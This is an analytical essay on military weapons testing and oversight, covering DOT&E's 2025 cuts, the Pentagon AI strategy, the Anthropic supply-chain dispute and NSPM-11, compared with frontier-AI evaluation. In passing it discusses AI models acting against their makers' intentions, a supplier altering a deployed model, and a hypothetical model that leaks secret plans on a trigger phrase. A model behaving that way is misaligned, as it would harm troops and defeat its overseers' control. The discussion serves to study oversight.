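Neither military testers nor company evaluators can permanently stop a release. The test director can only delay full-rate production until the report is finished, and the published terms for company evaluators include no power to delay. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is common for security flaws, but it may leave the public unable to object until after a decision.

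The power to cancel a weapon lies above the test office. A defense secretary cancelled the Sergeant York gun after reading the office's evaluation, and Congress can refuse to pay for a weapon. At an AI company, the decision to stop belongs to executives and directors, who answer to investors and are also expected to follow the company's own safety policies. Under SUBSAFE, the strictest arrangement, engineers who don't run the program can keep a submarine in port. Most weapons programs have no similar arrangement, and evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI don't have comparable power.

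### What requires state ownership?

Most of the military's advantages come from laws that Congress could extend to private companies. Congress could give a public testing office the right to see a company's test records, approve its test plans and send an unedited report to lawmakers. It could also require a named executive to accept each serious risk, and forbid a release until the office had reported. Aviation regulators already decide whether private manufacturers' designs may fly, and bank examiners can enter a bank without its permission. Anthropic's comparison with banking would be accurate if AI oversight were also backed by statute.

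The main remedy Khlaaf and Myers West propose doesn't depend on who owns the AI either. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on how much risk from AI is tolerable, and they expect this to take years or even decades. A government laboratory, even a military one, would need that agreement too. Until it existed, the laboratory would have to choose its own thresholds, much as companies do now.

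Government ownership would give officials direct control over training. They could halt a run or order a model retrained early, while the most effective fixes are still available, without going to court or renegotiating a contract. Ownership would also remove the commercial motive for hiding evidence from rivals, but military classification would probably replace it as a reason for secrecy. A foreign competitor would strengthen the argument that disclosure helps other developers.

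A government that regulates a private laboratory is separate from the people who want the model finished. If it owned the laboratory, it would have to create that separation inside the government, as Congress did for weapons in 1983.

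## Does the discipline hold when leaders want speed?

In 1983, Congress put weapons testers in a separate office, DOT&E, so that the officials who buy weapons could not silence them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to about a third of its civilian positions, which required no change in the law.

### The 2025 cuts

Hegseth gave his reasons in *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a Department of Defense memorandum. He wrote that an internal review had found "non-statutory functions" in the office that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The office would keep the work that the law requires and drop the rest. Hegseth limited it to 30 civilian positions and 15 military staff, put its senior executives on leave, and ended contractor support within a week. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. Nearly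 all of that had to come from contracts, because even 100 civilians at $300,000 each would cost only $30 million.

GAO published the number of authorized civilian positions before and after the cut:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
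| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

An authorized position may be vacant. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites a different figure from the same GAO review, 126 positions before the cut, 106 of them filled. Military Times reported the department's own count of 82 civilians and 12 military staff in post. These starting figures probably cover different groups or dates. Depending on which is used, the office lost between 63 and 76 percent of its civilians or civilian positions, and it has since regained some.

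The rebuilding favored space and cyber, while land warfare still had only five positions in January. The office also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That directorate would have been a natural choice to write the missing test procedures for generative AI.

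GAO reported in June 2026 that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had more programs than before, programs in fields they didn't know, or both. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with faults that nobody had documented. They also had no access to the department's raw test data for about two months, because Hegseth's order had stopped the contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the data.

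The office lost standing as well as staff. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in rank to a two-star general, which helped when they argued with the military services. Lower-ranking action officers now do that job on top of their own.

GAO described a risk but did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office missed. Most such faults take more than a year to appear. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, had told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the remaining staff would "unquestionably fail at their mission". His prediction was too strong, since they went on to publish an annual report covering dozens of programs.

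The office also shortened its oversight list, the programs whose testing it supervises. The list had between 237 and 266 programs in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight, so the drop isn't purely a loss of scrutiny. But the list shrank proportionally less than the staff did. There were about three programs for each authorized position before the cut and nearly four in January 2026. These ratios exclude the contractors who had done much of the analysis.

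### What Congress has done

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the reorganization "reckless and damaging". Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, also Democrats, objected in more detail in a letter that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) published that October. The department had told Warren on August 5 that the list contained 251 programs, and two days later the testing office posted a version without 94 of them. Those removed included an Army assault aircraft meant to replace some Black Hawk helicopters, and satellites that could support Golden Dome, the planned national missile defense. Warren and Norcross also cited press reports that the cuts were retaliation for putting Golden Dome on the list, but gave no direct evidence of this.

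The lawmakers wrote again in August 2026, after the office had removed all its annual reports from its website. Their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) quotes a law that requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report. They say Congress intended public release, which had been normal practice for decades. But the passage they quote requires only delivery to Congress, so a secretary could comply without releasing anything to the public.

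Congress has passed one relevant law since the cuts. Section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, and to fund outside research support, though how much is enough is open to argument. Congress also asked the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing, but by May 2026 the office had missed that deadline. The House's bill for fiscal 2027 has a section on the office's deputy directors, according to Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation. POGO (2026) reports that the House passed the bill 216 to 212 in July, but that a vote to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed. In mid-September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a final text.

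### Ways around full testing

The law that delays full-rate production until DOT&E has reported applies to major programs. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the department had increased its use of another route, the middle tier of acquisition, which Congress intended for prototypes and weapons that a program can finish within five years. As of February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them.

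Suppose the Army wants a swarm of drones that use AI to divide targets among themselves. If it buys them as a five-year prototype, the ban on full-rate production doesn't apply. The director of DOT&E could still add the swarm to the oversight list, but would have to find someone to supervise it, perhaps by dropping another program. The Army's own testers would examine it, but they answer to the Army, whose evaluations of the Sergeant York gun grew more favorable as they moved up the hierarchy. Directive 3000.09 might also require senior reviews, but these can't replace a field test.

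Secret programs are even harder to supervise. The reorganization reduced the office's secure workspace, where staff must read classified material. The law doesn't explicitly list classified or middle-tier programs among those the office must oversee, and GAO asked Congress to consider whether to add them.

Action officers worry that the services might choose the middle tier to avoid testing, but GAO reported this as a concern, not as something it had found the services doing. The faster route also doesn't guarantee speed. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) describes GAO's finding that middle-tier efforts keep missing their deadlines because they begin with immature technology.

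### "Speed wins"

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum setting out the AI strategy of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026). He describes military AI as a race and tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

Hegseth didn't define "imperfect alignment". AI researchers would take it to mean that a model sometimes acts against its makers' intentions, though he may have meant only that offices and policies would not be fully coordinated. If he meant the models, he compared the risks once, for every model and use, before anyone had measured them. That conflicts with MIL-STD-882, under which an official weighs each hazard separately and a more senior official signs for greater risks.

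The memorandum also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. This seems to include most of the discipline, such as MIL-STD-882E, the manual on testing AI, and the instruction that sets who may accept a risk. It may also include Directive 3000.09. The memorandum makes no exception for safety rules. The board can't waive the law on operational testing, which is one reason the limits of that law matter so much.

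*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary, argues that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into an exception that officials can negotiate away. The commentary includes testing among the things the strategy labels as blockers, though Hegseth's wording is less clear. He ordered officials to "eliminate blockers to" a list of activities that includes "test and evaluation", which could mean removing whatever slows testing. But the same sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation", which suggests that he regarded testing as an obstacle.

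The strategy requires the department to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI, by comparison, is due to take four months. The strategy also ties funding to measures of how much people use an AI system and how it affects their missions. Usage counts don't distinguish good advice from bad, because an officer who accepts a false targeting recommendation adds as much to the count as one who accepts a true one. Measures of mission impact could show the difference if someone checks the results, but the memorandum doesn't require an error rate. The only model property it orders officials to benchmark is "objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning.

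### The dispute with Anthropic

The strategy gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026, President Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply chain risk.

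Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

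The dispute combines two questions that a safety engineer would separate. One is whether a supplier may change a model after the military has tested it. The department is right to worry about that, because an unannounced change can make the test results worthless. The other is whether a supplier may refuse some uses. Such a refusal is a poor substitute for public rules, since a company can drop its limits at any time, but it is also a warning from people who know the model well. If the company loses its contract for refusing, the next supplier may not raise its doubts.

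### What NSPM-11 requires

The White House addressed the first question, and partly the second, in NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that also ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09. The four parts of its policy are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and provide the most advanced models "without delay". Under assurance, agencies must test their AI, and it must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

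The memorandum's definitions are better than one might expect from a document about speed. Robustness includes performance outside the conditions a system was designed for, and controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system. But the memorandum sets no thresholds or required number of tests, and no agency outside the national security establishment has to check the results. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

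Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law permits, though exceptions can last up to a year.

Requiring approval for changes is sound engineering. It resembles the rule that anyone who repairs a certified submarine must document the work, and it would stop a vendor from replacing a tested model overnight. But it would make the 30-day target harder to meet, because each new model would need fresh evidence.

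The ban on disabling a system is harder to judge. A targeting tool that its maker can switch off during a battle is dangerous to the troops using it. But if the maker discovered that the model leaks secret plans when it reads a certain phrase, the company could only warn the government. Officers would then have to decide whether the warning was genuine, find the affected systems, and shut them down. The government must therefore be able to monitor models and act quickly itself, and Toh and Mullins doubt that it can.

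NSPM-11 set two main deadlines, 90 and 120 days after its signing.

| Due in 2026 | Task | What is known of the result |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Update Directive 3000.09 | No public sign of it by early December |
| September 3 | Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Unclear |
| September 3 | Write a plan for computing facilities, including an AI test range | Unclear |
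| September 3 | Issue a classified annex | Outsiders can't check |
| October 3 | Submit standard methods for testing national security AI | Unclear, since officials may submit them privately |
| October 3 | Submit a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Unclear, for the same reason |
| October 3 | Update buying procedures so that agencies get new models quickly | Unclear |

The standard test methods matter most because they could fill the gap on generative AI in DOT&E's manual. The National Security Agency and the intelligence agencies were to send them to two White House officials for review, with publication to follow only "where appropriate". The methods may already exist, but contractors and outside researchers can't yet judge how good they are.

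### The case for moving faster

Troops can die because a weapon arrives late as well as because it is faulty. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The best example of the danger of delay comes from his critics Warren and Norcross, who point out that roadside bombs caused 75 percent of American casualties during the surge in Afghanistan. They credit testers with finding faults in mine-resistant vehicles and say the resulting improvements saved more than 2,000 lives. Much of the credit presumably belongs to the people who got the vehicles to Afghanistan, and every month of delay would have left troops in greater danger.

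Whether a test is worth waiting for depends on how long it takes. Suppose a new armored truck would prevent 20 deaths a month, so that delaying it for a three-month test would lead to 60 more deaths. Suppose also that there is a one-in-four chance the truck has a fault that the test would reveal and that would otherwise kill five soldiers a month for two years. Skipping the test would lead to 30 deaths on average, so it would be better to send the trucks and test them at the same time. If a software update would save as many lives and carried the same risk, but took two days to test, the delay would lead to between one and two deaths, and it would clearly be better to test first.

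The argument for speed is therefore weakest for the automated tests that suit AI models best, and stronger for field trials with human users, which take weeks no matter how fast the software runs.

Militaries also learn things in war that they can't learn on a test range. Hegseth thinks the war in Ukraine has shown that armies need a system built to adapt quickly more than they need any particular drone. He made this argument on September 30, 2026, when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to speed up the use of robotic weapons across the armed forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it will "fuse procurement with operations" so that troops, engineers and entrepreneurs can revise a weapon together. An interim team, Project Agincourt, is preparing for the command's planned start on October 1, 2027. The department needs legislation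 from Congress before then.

Putting users closer to designers would improve on the development of the Sergeant York, whose faults under realistic combat conditions emerged only after production had begun. But a commander who both buys drones and fights with them will have promised results in both roles, and will be a poor judge of whether the drones work. The command needs a law, and Congress could use that law to require an independent evaluation of the command's weapons.

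The military learns from fielding a system only if someone records the failures and can act on them. The V-22's managers learned of a clutch fault from experience in 2010, and five Marines died from the same fault 12 years later. Rare failures are also harder to catch this way, because the first sign of one may be the accident itself.

GAO found in December 2025 that leading companies get complex products to market quickly by testing in repeated short cycles and involving testers early. The department's policies for its two largest buying routes mostly lacked these practices. GAO made 13 recommendations, and according to Warren and Norcross, the department had addressed none of them by August 2026. Testing this way is the most promising way to reconcile speed with safety, but it requires more testers early in a program, and Hegseth's cuts left the department with fewer testers.

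### What protected the discipline

**Statutory requirements** have held up best. Hegseth's order preserved the office's legal duties, and his Barrier Removal Board can't waive them. But the office's capacity to carry out those duties can still shrink, because the statutes that created it didn't set its staffing level and Section 904 requires only a "sufficient" budget. The law also protects only the programs it names.

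The deputy directors' rank helped them get a hearing, but they lost that rank through a single memorandum. It would be more durable if Congress wrote it into law.

An **outside audit** by GAO is why the cuts can be described in this much detail. GAO is part of Congress, so the defense secretary can't reorganize it. In the 1990s its auditors opposed an attempt to weaken the test office, and the attempt failed. This time they arrived a year after the cuts. They can only recommend changes, but their findings will matter if lawmakers use them in a bill or a budget.

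The other protections drew their force from the **memory of a disaster**. Congress created the test office after weapons scandals, and SUBSAFE staff still study the loss of the *Thresher* every year. Warren and Norcross mentioned the M16 and the Sergeant York in their letter, four decades after the gun's cancellation. Institutions seem to keep such memories effective by repeating them, but even then they can fail under pressure. The Navy postponed the *Scorpion*'s safety inspections within a few years of losing the *Thresher*. Military AI has had no such accident, at least none that investigators have publicly traced to a frontier model, so its testers are asking for time and money to prevent a kind of disaster that hasn't happened.
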